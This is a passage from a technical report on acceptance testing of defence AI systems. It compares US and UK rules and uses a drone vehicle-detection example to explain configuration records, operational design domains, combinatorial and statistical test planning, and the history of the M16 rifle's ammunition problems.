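# Acceptance testing of defence AI systems: what a pass shows and what an acceptance decision must state

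## What acceptance is and who decides

Acceptance testing is the testing a buyer relies on to decide whether to take a product. Armed forces have long tested ships, radios and aircraft this way, and they now do the same with systems that use artificial intelligence (AI), such as software that finds objects in images or proposes a route for a convoy. Testers run the system under agreed conditions and compare the results with criteria set beforehand. The accepting authority, the person or body that answers for the decision, then decides whether the force will use the system. In this report, acceptance means that authority's decision to take a system for a stated use, with its known faults and risks.

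Suppose that an army has more drone video than its analysts can watch, so it orders a software component that marks vehicles. The component draws a box around whatever it classifies as a vehicle, and a human analyst looks at the boxes and decides what to report. The component doesn't pick targets or control weapons. The supplier trained the component's model on video in which people had already marked the vehicles. The army has set a pass criterion, which is the measured value, fixed before the test, that a system must reach to pass. In this case, the component must detect at least 90% of the vehicles in the test video. This is an ordinary case. *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), the UK Ministry of Defence rulebook usually cited as JSP 936, lists object detection for surveillance first among its in-scope examples.

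### Four acts that go by one name

"It passed" can refer to any of four acts. Testing produces data about how a system behaves under stated conditions. Evaluation judges those data against stated criteria. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) separates both from the decision to field the system. The authority that makes this decision is typically outside the test organisation and weighs the evaluators' judgment alongside operational need, cost and schedule. If the system is purchased, the buyer also accepts delivery under the contract by confirming that the supplier has delivered what it promised.

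In the drone example, testing means playing the test video through the component and counting the boxes. Evaluation means comparing the count with 90% and judging whether the video resembles the places where the army flies. An official who signs for the software accepts a delivery, but none of these steps gives an analyst permission to use it.

Contract acceptance and fielding are easy to confuse, but either can happen without the other. If the contract doesn't require a component to work in snow, the supplier can meet every clause and be paid for one that is useless in snow. A force in a hurry may also field a prototype that is still unfinished under its contract.

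*Responsible Procurement of Military Artificial Intelligence* (Goussac and Boulanin, 2026) describes a typical procurement as six phases, from assessing operational needs and specifying technical requirements, through tendering and selection, to managing the contract and reviewing the result. The 90% figure belongs in the technical requirements, which are written long before anyone has a component to test. For software-heavy systems the phases often overlap and repeat, so a component may go through all four acts again with each release.

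| Act | Usual point in a procurement | United States | United Kingdom |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Testing | From early development onwards | Contractor, developmental testers, operational test agency | Supplier, trials units, hired test services |
| Evaluation | After each test, before the decision it informs | Operational test agency; for selected programmes also the Pentagon's test director | Verification team separate from the developers; risk owners judge whether the evidence suffices |
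| Contract acceptance | Delivery | Contracting officer | The project's delivery team, under an agreed plan |
| Decision to field | Before use, and again at major releases | Milestone decision authority | Receiving organisation, with approval at a level that depends on the risk |

The contract matters more to the later acts than its place in the table suggests because, as Goussac and Boulanin point out, it fixes what the supplier must deliver and prove. They conclude that buyers need to be able to test suppliers' claims independently. That ability is of little use if the contract gives the testers nothing to examine. Under the US Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), the main American rulebook for operational testing of AI, test organisations therefore work with the programme manager on contract terms that secure access to training data, trained models and training methods.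 CSIS's *Redesigning UK Defense Procurement for the AI Era* (2026), a brief from a Washington think tank, argues that Britain has made buying faster but has not yet adapted it to the peculiarities of AI, and that the ministry should become a more intelligent customer.

### Who decides in the United States

*DoD Instruction 5000.98* (2024), issued by the US Department of Defense (which now also calls itself the Department of War), sets the overarching rules for operational testing of all American defence systems, with or without AI. In operational testing, trained operators use a production-representative system under realistic conditions. A government operational test agency plans and runs the testing, using data that the contractor and developmental testers have already gathered where possible. GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, has recommended that the department's policies also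 require testers to take part in acquisition strategies.

The agency then evaluates what it has measured. For programmes on a special oversight list, the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation analyses the same data independently and reports to the Secretary of Defense, Congress and others. The Pentagon cut back the Director's office in 2025.

The milestone decision authority, the official responsible for moving a programme from one stage to the next, decides whether to field a system, not the agency or the Director. For that official, the test reports are advice about risk. One rule comes close to giving the Director a veto, because a major defence programme may not go beyond low-rate initial production until the Director has submitted a report on the initial operational test. But the rule only requires the report to be submitted, so an unfavourable report also satisfies it.

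The timing of the decision depends on the acquisition pathway. The drone component would probably follow the software pathway, which requires a first usable capability within a year of the department committing funds and new capabilities at least once a year after that. The test before a release may be a full initial operational test or a smaller assessment, depending on how critical the capability is to the mission. A separate pathway covers urgent needs that a programme can meet in under two years, and its test strategy must schedule a further assessment after deployment. An American decision to field a system can therefore come before some of the evidence about it.

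### Who decides in the United Kingdom

The UK Ministry of Defence's *Test and Evaluation (T&E)* guidance, updated in January 2026, defines test and evaluation together as the disciplined collection and analysis of evidence about how systems behave and perform. The ministry buys some of this work from industry. In a notice about test services for the 2030s, it wrote that it wants testing to deliver military advantage, "not just equipment acceptance". Contract acceptance can have its own planning document. The ministry's *Integrated Test, Evaluation and Acceptance Plan (ITEAP)* (2023) for a naval command training system, for instance, is an appendix to the statement of work.

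More people share the decision to use an AI system. Under JSP 936, the UK Ministry of Defence requires risk owners to judge throughout a system's life whether the evidence for it is adequate. Each of the ministry's main budget-holding organisations must also appoint a Responsible AI Senior Officer. When a system moves from development into operational use, the receiving organisation's officer must understand and accept the risk of using it.

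Some systems need approval from higher up. Project teams rate each use of AI by its ethical risk, and the level of approval depends on the residual risk, which is what remains after all planned safeguards are in place. Minor and moderate risks stay within the organisation. Major risks go to a defence-wide body, such as the committee that approves investments. Severe and critical risks go to the Second Permanent Under Secretary, one of the ministry's most senior civil servants, or in exceptional cases to ministers, even if the project costs little.

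American rules tie the acceptance decision to a point in a programme and the official in charge of it, while British rules tie it to the size of the risk and whoever will carry it. The acceptance of a British system will therefore probably have more than one signature. The decision on the drone component, as described, might be made entirely within the organisation that flies the drones. If someone later connected its boxes to a weapon, the ministry's category of AI "in kinetic effects" would apply and the project would need special attention from the centre. It might also need a weapons review, which examines whether the law would prohibit a new weapon, means or method of warfare in some or all circumstances.

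### Why the answer must be yes or no

Test evidence is a matter of degree. A detection rate, for example, has a margin of error and is measured only in some places and some kinds of weather. The authority must still decide yes or no, because the analysts will either have the boxes on their screens or not, and the unit could not act on an answer in between.

A pass criterion turns a measured rate into a pass or a fail, but the acceptance decision also depends on need, cost, schedule and the consequences of a mistake. JSP 936 requires confidence in a system to match how much people rely on it, and requires projects to demonstrate performance targets with a confidence that matches the risk of failure. The same test results could therefore justify accepting a component that prompts an analyst but rejecting the identical component if it cues a gun.

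The decision also depends on what the system would replace. The UK Ministry of Defence allows a project to argue that an AI system brings no more risk than the technology or human judgment it replaces. If unaided analysts miss a third of the vehicles, a component that falls slightly short of the 90% criterion may still be worth having. The authority would then be accepting a failed criterion and should record that openly. The authority can also refuse a system, and JSP 936 requires it to do so where the difficulty of assuring the system itself creates too much risk.

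Most of the nuance in an acceptance decision goes into the conditions of approval. An authority can approve use only by day, only for six months, or only where a second analyst checks the empty frames, but each of these is still a yes-or-no decision on a narrower question. Matters of degree can go into an assurance case, which is a structured set of claims, the evidence for them and the argument that connects the two. Richard and colleagues go further for agentic systems, meaning AI that pursues a goal over many steps and uses tools. They treat fielding as a continuing act because some of the evidence exists only once these systems are in service. That seems right, but it still requires yes-or-no decisions, and more of them.

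### How a learned model differs from written software

Acceptance relies so heavily on tests partly because of how this software is made. In conventional software, a programmer writes the rules. If a requirement calls for a warning below 100 metres, some line of code compares the altitude with 100. An inspector can go from the requirement to that line, or from the line back to the requirement that explains it, which engineers call traceability. JSP 936 describes the usual chain, from requirements on the whole system, to what the software must do, to how it will do it, to the code and its verification.

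The vehicle marker's developers trained its model on a large number of video frames in which people had marked the vehicles. A training program repeatedly adjusted the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, to shrink the gap between the model's boxes and the human marks. The result is a very large file of numbers, with no line that describes a vehicle. Nobody can tell by reading the file whether the model can recognise a truck under a camouflage net.

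The UK Ministry of Defence acknowledges that machine learning often breaks the link between a requirement and a statement of how the software will meet it. Instead, it has the developer demonstrate that the training algorithm and the data requirements together meet the intent of the original requirement. Choosing the training video thus becomes part of specifying the system. If the army needs the component to work over snow, the description of the data has to include that requirement, because there is nowhere else to state it. The US Department of Defense notes in DoD Manual 5000.101 that two training runs on the same data can produce different models, so a supplier that retrains the component on the same video may deliver something that behaves differently.

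Because an evaluator can learn less from reading the code, they depend more on observed behaviour, and it matters who has seen the data beforehand. The terms for this data can mislead. In the American manual, developers and testers share the "test dataset", and only the "independent test dataset" is hidden from developers. In JSP 936, the development team holds the "test data" and a separate team holds the "verification data". A supplier that reports 93% "on test data" may therefore be using the term correctly under either rulebook, even if its own engineers worked with that data.

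### What the two rulebooks cover

DoD Manual 5000.101 took effect on 9 December 2024, together with its parent instruction. It concentrates on supervised learning (training on examples that come with the right answer) because test procedures are most mature there. It expressly excludes generative AI (models that produce text, images or other content), reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and "other advanced types of AI". The manual says it will be updated when procedures for these mature. The boundary is slightly unclear, since the manual also tells testers to plan for hallucinations, which its glossary defines as a fault of generated content. The manual clearly covers the vehicle marker. If the supplier replaced it with a general-purpose model that describes the scene in words, the manual would no longer apply, though the analyst's job might hardly change.

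The promised update had not appeared by July 2026, when the US Department of War's *DoW Manuals & Publications* list still showed the original date and no change. It is worth checking the list again before relying on the exclusion after that date, because related rules are changing. The *Policies and Guides Change Log*, kept by DAU, the Pentagon's acquisition university, records a new process for setting military requirements in January 2026 and a revision of the general acquisition instruction in April.

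DoD Instruction 5000.98 covers every system that the department acquires through its regular acquisition process, including generative AI, and it puts AI experts on test teams where appropriate. But generative AI has no binding set of operational test procedures of its own. Guidebooks fill some of the gap, including one from February 2025 on developmental testing of AI-enabled systems. According to CSIAC (2025), a Pentagon information centre, guidebooks help testers carry out the requirements that instructions and manuals set. The department's page on *Developmental Test & Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence Enabled Systems* describes the methods and tools as still emerging.

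The department is meanwhile still buying AI systems. In June 2026 it launched Agent Network, which is meant to use AI agents to scan intelligence and operational systems and offer options to commanders. Richard and colleagues cite its promise of "rigorous testing, operational evaluation and oversight". Such agents usually run on generative models, which the manual leaves out, so officials will have to decide much of what "rigorous" means separately for each programme.

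JSP 936 Part 1, in its version 1.1 of November 2024, has a different scope. It covers large language models in personnel applications and reinforcement learning in command and control, but excludes public search engines, predictive text and office assistants whose output carries little risk. Because it is so broad, it gives less detail. The cover note calls the document an aiming point, because many of the supporting tools did not yet exist, and tells teams that cannot comply to understand the risk and plan a route to compliance. The ministry committed to reviewing the document at least every two years, which made a review due by November 2026. Version 1.1 still appears to be the current public version.

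Part 2 holds the guidance. *Supporting Resources*, a page from a research project with the ministry's science laboratory, lists it as an ethical risk assessment toolkit that the general public cannot obtain. The Defence AI Centre's AI Practitioner's Handbook provided more practical help in 2026. According to Whittaker's law firm summary, *AI and Defence*, the handbook maps activities, evidence and escalation routes for development teams and senior officers, but its material on law, ethics and governance was still in development.

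British policy is also about to change. In *Putting Artificial Intelligence (AI) at the heart of UK Defence* (2026), a letter published in June, the Defence Secretary, the Chief of the Defence Staff and three other senior leaders of the UK Ministry of Defence promised a new strategic approach to AI and said they aim to make frontier models available at every level of classification as soon as possible. They also plan to explore, with the government's AI Security Institute, ways to rapidly evaluate "any model, from any supplier for any task". Until such evaluation is possible, a British risk owner who receives a language model must follow rules that plainly apply to it, but has few settled methods for producing the evidence required.

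## Recording what was tested and under which conditions

An accepting authority often first sees a test result as a single figure, such as "the component detected 93% of the vehicles". That figure describes how one test article, the exact item that the testers ran, performed under one set of conditions. To use it, the authority needs a record of the configuration, meaning everything that determines how the test article behaves, and a record of the conditions, such as the terrain, the light and the kinds of vehicle in the video. Testers can easily write both records during the test but can seldom reconstruct them a year later.

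### The configuration record

A part number and a software version describe a conventional radio almost completely, but the behaviour of an AI component also depends on things that its engineers may not consider part of the product. The record for the army's vehicle marker would need at least these entries.

| Item | What to write down | What an omission can hide |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sensor | Camera, lens, resolution, video format | Blurrier video in service |
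| Processor | Computer, chip, operating system, drivers | Late or dropped frames |
| Software build | Build number and all settings | A changed setting |
| Model weights | A fingerprint of the file | A retrained model under an old name |
| Compression | Whether and how someone shrank the model | Lost detections of small vehicles |
| Prompts | None here; for a language model, the full standing instructions | Different instructions in service |
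| Tools | Any other software that the component can call | A tool that the testers never connected |
| Data sources | Maps and live feeds, with their dates | Stale or missing inputs |
| Operator training | Courses and experience of the analysts in the test | Experts in the test, novices in the unit |

Suppose the supplier measures 93% with the full-size model on a workstation. The army's laptops are slower, so an engineer compresses the model by storing each weight in 8 bits instead of 32. The smaller model runs fast enough but misses some vehicles that cover only a few pixels. Both versions are named "release 2.3", and the test report identifies the model only by that name, so nobody can now tell whether the 93% applies to the laptops. The measurement may have been sound, but the authority can't use it, and the surest remedy is to repeat the test.

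The US Department of Defense anticipates this problem in DoD Manual 5000.101, where it tells evaluators to consider the effects of compression or conversion when a model moves between platforms. A cryptographic hash, a short string that a program computes from a file, would have told the two files apart, because in practice any change to a file produces a different hash.

Settings are easier to overlook. The vehicle marker gives each possible vehicle a score and draws a box only if the score exceeds a threshold. If the testers set the threshold at 0.3 and the unit later raises it to 0.6 because analysts see too many boxes around sheds, the marker will find fewer vehicles, even though its weights and build number have not changed.

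In JSP 936, the UK Ministry of Defence requires projects to apply matching controls to an AI system and all data that influence its output. For a system built on a language model, those data would reasonably include the documents it searches. If an agent's memory or tools change in use, the test record also needs a date and time.

Whether operator training matters depends on the claim. It does not affect the share of vehicles that the system marks with a box, but it can affect the share that the analyst reports to a commander. For that second measure, a test with the army's six best analysts is weak evidence of how a newly trained analyst would perform.

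### When the test system differs from the field system

Testers often have to work without the final system, because it doesn't exist yet or a unit is using it. If a project demonstrates performance in a different system environment, paragraph 175 of JSP 936 requires it to analyse, understand and mitigate the differences. The rule also applies when a force moves an AI component from one operational system to another with different computing hardware or inputs.

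For the vehicle marker, the project might find that the testers used a workstation and recorded video, whereas the unit has laptops and receives live video over a radio link that sometimes drops frames.

The change of computer is easy to analyse because an engineer can play the same video on both machines and compare the boxes. DoD Manual 5000.101 lists this technique, differential testing, which treats disagreement between similar implementations as a sign of a fault. Nobody has to mark the vehicles by hand, but the test can't reveal a vehicle that both machines miss. The radio link is harder to analyse because the project would need video recorded over a real link, or a trial flight. The project might mitigate the difference by forbidding use when the link falls below a stated quality.

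Paragraph 176 covers substantive modifications to a system that already hosts the AI, and gives processors and operating systems as examples. For these, the ministry requires the project to go beyond analysis and demonstrate that performance is still satisfactory. The directive doesn't define "substantive" further. A new operating system on the laptops clearly counts, but a new graphics driver is arguable, and whoever later decides about retesting will have to settle such cases. Both paragraphs can only be applied with a good configuration record, because without one nobody can list the differences.

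### A rifle that passed with other ammunition

The same problem arose with the XM16E1, the US Army's version of the rifle that became the M16A1. Its early cartridges contained IMR 4475, a DuPont powder. According to the US Army's *Report of the M16 Rifle Review Panel* (1968), a purchase of 600,000 rounds had met the requirements for both bullet speed and chamber pressure, but when the Army wanted 150 million rounds, DuPont said it couldn't meet both. The project manager said the small order had met them because the makers had picked the best powder from several lots.

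In 1964 the Army therefore approved other powders, including Olin Mathieson's WC 846, a "ball" powder with roughly spherical grains. Time's *Powder Pains* reported that from that year Olin supplied most of the rifle's ammunition with ball powder. The rifle fired faster with this powder. The limit was 850 rounds a minute, and Colt, the rifle's manufacturer, found the rate excessively high when it tested WC 846 in rifles with the standard buffer, a part that affects the rate of fire.

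A 1967 investigation by a subcommittee of the House Armed Services Committee found that the Army had let Colt run acceptance tests with DuPont's type of powder while most ammunition in the field contained ball powder. The rifles passed, but with a powder that most soldiers didn't have. The project manager had already written in December 1965 that one of the approved powders was directly related to an increase in malfunctions. When members of the subcommittee visited units in Vietnam, at least half of the men they interviewed had experienced serious malfunctions, according to an Army memorandum quoted by Defense Media Network. The powder wasn't the only cause. An Army investigation in Vietnam blamed poor cleaning for cartridge cases that stuck in the chamber.

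A similar mix-up had affected the cartridges, which Remington developed using a test chamber agreed with the rifle's developers. The rifle's designer then changed the shape of the chamber in Colt's production model, and nobody told Remington or the project manager. Cartridges made to fit the test chamber jammed tightly into the production chamber, which raised the pressure and blew out their primers. Remington's staff said they had been unable to get a production rifle.

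The Army introduced a new buffer to reduce the rifle's high rate of fire, and ball powder worked satisfactorily with it. But in a trial in Panama in January 1968, a newer DuPont powder that had done well with the old buffer contributed to more malfunctions with the new one, and the Department of Defense suspended the powder's use in ordinary cartridges. How well each buffer worked depended on the powder. Estimates of the rifle's reliability also varied with the setting, from 296 rounds per malfunction in Panama to 1,922 in acceptance firing and 12,400 in data from Southeast Asia. None of these numbers would help someone decide whether to issue the weapon without a record of the rifle, the cartridge and the conditions.

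### Writing conditions as factors and ranges

The second record usually takes the form of an operational design domain (ODD), the conditions under which a system is designed to work. Engineers use the term mostly for automated vehicles. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (Wiesbrock, 2026) quotes a road-vehicle definition that covers environment, geography, time of day and the presence or absence of certain traffic or road features.

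An ODD for the vehicle marker might specify heights of 300 to 1,500 metres above the ground; sun, cloud or dusk; desert, grassland or towns without snow; and vehicles at least four metres long, whether in the open, partly hidden or under camouflage netting. Each part is a factor with a range or a list of values. Each entry must be measurable. A planner can compare "visibility above five kilometres" with tomorrow's forecast but can only guess at what "good visibility" means.

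Finding the factors takes some imagination, but the US Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) has lists to start from. Its weather list includes humidity, sun angle and wind, its terrain list includes surface colour, and its background clutter list includes wildlife and bystanders. It also has headings for threats and friendly forces. The guidebook covers systems that act physically, not decision aids like the vehicle marker, but a test team could use the same lists for those too.

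Once the ranges are fixed, testers choose cases around their limits. Under JSP 936, verification data should include edge cases inside, on and beyond the boundary. For height, that could mean flights at 350, 1,500 and 1,700 metres. Beyond the boundary, the component doesn't need to reach 90%, but the project must demonstrate that the component behaves safely. At 1,700 metres, a message that the drone is too high would be safe, but a blank screen would be dangerous because the analyst might conclude there are no vehicles.

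Edge cases inside the boundary are harder to choose. Analysts can say which scenes confuse people, and some kinds of vehicle may be very rare in the training data. The autonomy guidebook recommends starting with large batches of cheap tests and saving expensive ones for conditions where the result is in doubt. A test adds little evidence if everyone expects the system to pass easily or to fail. This approach uses the budget sensibly, but it fills the test set with hard cases. Testers should report those cases separately, because a detection rate from deliberately difficult video isn't an estimate of the rate in ordinary use.

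### Counting the combinations

Conditions can cause trouble in combination, as the buffer and the powder did. Take four factors from the vehicle marker's ODD and give each three values: height (low, medium, high), light (sun, cloud, dusk), ground (desert, grassland, town) and concealment (open, partly hidden, netted). Testing all 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 81 combinations would already take a great deal of flying. Twenty factors with three values each would make about 3.5 billion combinations. The US Department of Defense estimates in the autonomy guidebook that an autonomous system could easily face billions to trillions.

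Combinatorial testing reduces the number. In its pairwise form, every value of each factor must occur at least once with every value of every other factor. Four factors form six pairs of factors, and each of those has 3 × 3 = 9 pairs of values, so there are 54 pairs to cover. One flight covers six of them. No plan can therefore manage with fewer than 54 ÷ 6 = 9 flights, and nine are enough:

| Flight | Height | Light | Ground | Concealment |
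| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Low | Sun | Desert | Open |
| 2 | Low | Cloud | Grassland | Partly hidden |
| 3 | Low | Dusk | Town | Netted |
| 4 | Medium | Sun | Grassland | Netted |
| 5 | Medium | Cloud | Town | Open |
| 6 | Medium | Dusk | Desert | Partly hidden |
| 7 | High | Sun | Town | Partly hidden |
| 8 | High | Cloud | Desert | Netted |
| 9 | High | Dusk | Grassland | Open |

The plan needs 9 flights instead of 81, and the saving grows quickly with the number of factors. For the twenty factors above, fewer than twenty flights would cover every pair.

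The plan leaves some three-way combinations of conditions untested. No flight films a netted vehicle from high up at dusk, although flight 9 combines height with dusk, flight 8 combines height with netting, and flight 3 combines dusk with netting. A model that copes with any two of these conditions but fails when all three coincide could still do well on all nine flights. The four factors have 4 × 27 = 108 three-way combinations. Each flight covers four of them, so the plan covers 36 and leaves 72 untested.

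Combinatorial testing aims to test all possible interactions of the inputs, according to the glossary of DoD Manual 5000.101. A contractor who has covered only pairs of factors may still use the term, so the record should state how many factors the plan combines at a time. It should also give the number of vehicles filmed on each flight, because one success in one combination proves very little about a learned model.

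Testers can use the same count to measure coverage after the fact. Suppose the army labels its existing video by the four factors and finds 45 of the 54 pairs, or 83% coverage. If all nine missing pairs involve netting, the component has never been tested on a netted vehicle. The list of missing pairs is therefore more useful to an accepting authority than the percentage.

Other measures can supplement this one. The American manual suggests comparing the test data with the training data, since a test on near-copies of the training video is too easy. It also suggests checking whether combinations of conditions that occur in the field also occur in the test. Engineers also measure how much of the program's code a test runs, or how many of a neural network's units it activates. Those figures may help a developer find faults, but they don't show an authority whether anyone tested the component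 under particular conditions, such as over a town at dusk.

### Describing an ODD as a probability distribution

How often each condition occurs can decide whether a system passes, but a list of ranges doesn't include this. Wiesbrock, an engineer at a German testing company, gives the example of a system that recognises 95% of cats and 85% of dogs. One tester uses 900 pictures of cats and 100 of dogs and measures 94%. Another reverses the numbers and measures 86%. Germany has about four cats for every three dogs, and a test in that proportion gives 90.7%. Against a 90% criterion, the first tester would pass the system and the second would fail it, although neither has made a mistake.

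The army's vehicle marker could easily pass its test and then detect a smaller share of vehicles in the field. Suppose it detects 96% of vehicles on open ground and 76% of those among trees. If nine-tenths of the vehicles in the test video are in the open, the overall rate is 0.9 × 96 + 0.1 × 76 = 94%, which is a pass. In a wooded region where four in ten vehicles are among trees, the rate would be 0.6 × 96 + 0.4 × 76 = 88%.

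Wiesbrock proposes that the operational design domain (ODD) include how often each kind of situation occurs. An engineer first draws up an ontology, a structured list of the things that can occur, their properties and their relations, and uses it to divide all situations into classes, each with a probability. There are too many combinations to assign every probability by hand, so the engineer specifies only how often each value occurs overall and adds rules for values that depend on each other, such as temperature and season. Algorithms calculate the rest. The engineer should keep dividing the classes until the system is about equally likely to fail in any situation within a class.

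Testers can then draw cases at random according to the probabilities. They can also reweight old results, as in the calculation for the wooded region, although this makes the estimate less certain if the old test contained few vehicles among trees. The proposal dates from September 2026 and its worked example is automatic train operation, so defence testers have little experience to draw on. Wiesbrock concedes that testers with realistic resources can hardly divide the classes finely enough, but argues that a rough statistical model is better than none.

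In the proposal, Wiesbrock considers the results of combinatorial testing invalid without statistical information about the target environment. This criticism is right if the aim is to estimate an overall detection rate. A third of the flights in the nine-flight plan involve netting, but perhaps only one vehicle in fifty is netted in the field, so an average over the nine flights would not estimate the detection rate there. The criticism is too harsh if the aim is to find combinations of conditions in which the component fails, because a random sample might contain hardly any netted vehicles at dusk, whereas the plan guarantees at least one such flight. The army would probably want both kinds of test.

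An average can also hide a serious weakness. If 2% of vehicles are netted, a component that misses all of them but finds 94% of the rest still finds 92% overall. Wiesbrock gives a similar example, in which a system meets its overall limit for missing people on a railway track but misses people with dark skin far more often than the limit allows. Setting a separate criterion for each group that matters addresses this problem.

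The UK Ministry of Defence already requires part of this record. JSP 936 requires project teams to describe the distributions of training and test data as part of the software requirements. It also warns that the model may need extra examples of rare classes to learn to recognise them. The best class proportions for training may therefore differ from those that give a realistic estimate of performance in the field, and the record should include both.

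### Keeping test data away from developers

Test data lose much of their value if developers have worked with them, however well the data match the field. American testers therefore withhold an independent test dataset from developers, and it must share no instance with the data used for training, tuning or the developers' own tests. Test organisations work with a trusted agent to maintain the test data, and they build the independent dataset on existing scenarios, such as those for defence planning. The dataset must represent operational use, allow for erroneous inputs and contain some examples unlike the training data. The US Department of Defense also expects it to grow over time.

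Requiring that training and test data share "no instance" is a weak condition for video. Two frames taken a second apart are different instances, but they show the same truck on the same road. If a program divides the frames at random, developers will train on near-copies of the test frames. The army should hold back all footage from some flights for testing, and preferably all footage from some places. JSP 936 similarly says that teams should, where possible, collect verification data separately from training data.

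A hidden dataset also becomes a less reliable test with repeated use, because a supplier that submits ten releases and learns the score each time can keep whatever changes raised it, without ever seeing the video. This is a good reason to add new video between releases. The conditions record should therefore include who held the data, who had access to it and how many times the supplier had already received a score.

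### What simulation may stand in for

No army will film every combination of conditions in its ODD, and some would be dangerous to stage. Simulation can cover some of the missing combinations. A simulator could render a netted truck in a town at dusk as seen from 1,500 metres, then repeat the scene with a hundred different sun angles. The autonomy guidebook recommends simulation for unsafe conditions and very large numbers of scenarios, but only as a complement to live testing.

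According to the US Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025), the best simulation runs the system's actual software in real time on realistic sensor inputs. Testers who run the software on a different operating system or processor from the intended one may miss important ways it can fail. The army may therefore need a contract that gives it the right to run the supplier's software inside a government simulator.

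Validation is harder, because a simulated street may look convincing to an officer but affect the model differently from a real one. The model may depend on fine texture or camera noise that people don't notice. JSP 936 therefore asks projects to validate synthetic data from the perspective of the AI. One direct way is to recreate some real flights in the simulator and compare the results. If the component finds 91% of vehicles in the real video and 98% in the simulated version, the simulator is too easy. Even if the averages match, the component might be missing different vehicles in each. The autonomy guidebook recommends comparing variability as well as the mean. When live results disagree with the simulation, it recommends repairing the simulation and repeating the tests.

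Even when a simulator matches live results well, validation methods can't show that it is accurate under conditions where nobody has live data and the system's behaviour may change abruptly, as the US Department of Defense acknowledges in the AI guidebook. If all the real flights took place over grassland, their agreement with the simulator provides little reason to believe its results for a town. A simulated failure is easier to use, because testers can try to reproduce it on one real flight, whereas one flight isn't enough to confirm a simulated success under unvalidated conditions. The record should therefore keep simulated and live results separate and include the simulator's version and settings.

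### The approved ODD

The ODD describes what the designers intended. Test results then determine the approved ODD, which paragraph 177 of JSP 936 defines as the environment in which the AI has been demonstrated to achieve acceptable performance. The ministry requires projects to define the approved ODD clearly in the operating context.

Suppose the vehicle marker met its criterion on most flights but did badly from high up at dusk, and the army never managed to film netted vehicles. The approved ODD might then allow flights up to 1,500 metres by day and up to 900 metres at dusk, over desert, grassland or towns without snow. It would also state that nobody has shown acceptable performance on netted vehicles. The height limit depends on the light, so listing allowed heights and light conditions separately would be wrong.

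Deciding which conditions an approval covers takes some judgment. Suppose the testers flew at 300, 900 and 1,500 metres. The approval can also cover 1,200 metres if detection declines gradually with height, since performance there should lie between the results at 900 and 1,500. That reasoning fails if the software switches to a different image size at 1,000 metres. The AI guidebook recommends asking whether performance degrades gracefully at the boundaries or suddenly breaks, and a few flights at intermediate heights would help to answer that. Anyone who argues that the approval covers untested conditions should record the argument beside the test results.

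### The objection that nobody can describe a battlefield in advance

The operational design domain (ODD) is an idea from road traffic, and a sceptic can reasonably doubt that it transfers to war. Roads have standard signs, published rules and years of traffic statistics, and most drivers aren't trying to fool an automated car. An enemy who learns that the component struggles with netting will use more of it, and last year's figures for how often netting appears will no longer apply. On this view, an ODD for war describes only the test range, and its official-sounding name is misleading.

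The enemy controls only some of the conditions a system will face. The army chooses the camera, the height and the hour of the flight, and the season and terrain are the same for both sides. An ODD can describe these conditions about as well as it could describe those on a road, and many failures will come from such ordinary causes. The XM16E1 rifle, for example, had trouble with its own side's ammunition.

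The operational design domain (ODD) marks the conditions for which evidence exists, so a unit can tell when it has gone beyond them. This makes it useful even if it doesn't predict battlefield conditions. The UK Ministry of Defence's JSP 936 says that risk analyses should include adversarial environments and excursions beyond the ODD, and it requires assurance of how the AI behaves wherever such excursions are reasonably likely. The project must consider whether the system should then stop safely or keep working in a reduced form.

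The objection is much stronger against probabilities. A frequency of 2% for netted vehicles is only an estimate of what the enemy has done so far. For any factor the enemy can choose, the authority should look at the detection rate for the worst value and give little weight to the average. An approved ODD that excludes netting would also be hard to obey, since the unit can't know before a flight whether the vehicles will be under nets. The authority can restrict height and light because the crew can check them, but for netting it has to decide whether the component is still worth using when some vehicles are concealed.

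Measures of coverage don't reveal factors that nobody thought of. If the test team never listed inflatable decoys, it could test the vehicle marker on every combination in the plan without including one. Roads also have unlisted hazards, but in war an enemy has a reason to look for them. People with recent combat experience should therefore help to write the list of factors, and the record should state who they were and when they last revised the list.

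## How much a pass proves statistically

Once the configuration and conditions are on record, the accepting authority can judge how strongly a test result supports a claim about the component. Any test covers only a sample of the vehicles the army will film, so a good score may be partly luck. Testers can calculate how much luck could have affected the score, but only if they fixed the test plan before seeing any results.

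### The zero-failure rule

In the simplest plan, testers run a fixed number of trials and pass the system only if every trial succeeds. Suppose that each trial succeeds with probability R and that no trial affects another. Two trials then both succeed with probability R × R, and n trials all succeed with probability Rⁿ.

Testers want a system that is no better than R to have little chance of such a perfect run. If they will tolerate a chance of at most 1 − C, where C is the confidence, they need:

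Rⁿ ≤ 1 − C

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(R) ≤ ln(1 − C). Because ln(R) is negative, dividing by it reverses the inequality:

n ≥ ln(1 − C) / ln(R)

To show a success rate of at least 90% with 95% confidence, testers need 29 trials without a failure, because ln(0.05) / ln(0.9) = 28.4. The same formula gives the other entries in this table.

| Success rate to be shown | Trials at 80% confidence | Trials at 95% confidence | Trials at 99% confidence |
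| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 90% | 16 | 29 | 44 |
| 99% | 161 | 299 | 459 |
| 99.9% | 1,609 | 2,995 | 4,603 |

Raising confidence from 95% to 99% takes about 50% more trials, but each additional nine in the success rate multiplies the number of trials by ten. At 95% confidence, the number of trials needed is roughly three divided by the failure rate.

The 95% confidence figure means that a system with a true success rate of 90% or less would pass at most 5% of the time. People often misread it as a 95% chance that a system that passes is good. The share of good systems among those that pass also depends on how many good ones entered the test, which the formula doesn't include.

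### Good systems that fail and bad systems that pass

The consumer's risk is the chance that a bad system passes, and the producer's risk is the chance that a good system fails. With 29 trials and no failures allowed, a system that is truly 90% reliable passes with probability 0.9²⁹, or about 5%. A system that is truly 98% reliable passes with probability 0.98²⁹, or about 56%. This plan therefore protects the army well against a bad system but would reject a very good one about 44% of the time.

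The remedy is to run more trials and allow a few failures. If the plan allows up to c failures, the chance of passing is the sum of the binomial probabilities for 0, 1, 2 and so on up to c failures:

P(pass) = Σ (n choose k) × (1 − R)ᵏ × Rⁿ⁻ᵏ, for k from 0 to c

The plans below all keep the consumer's risk just under 5%.

| Failures allowed | Trials | Chance that a 90% system passes | Chance that a 98% system fails |
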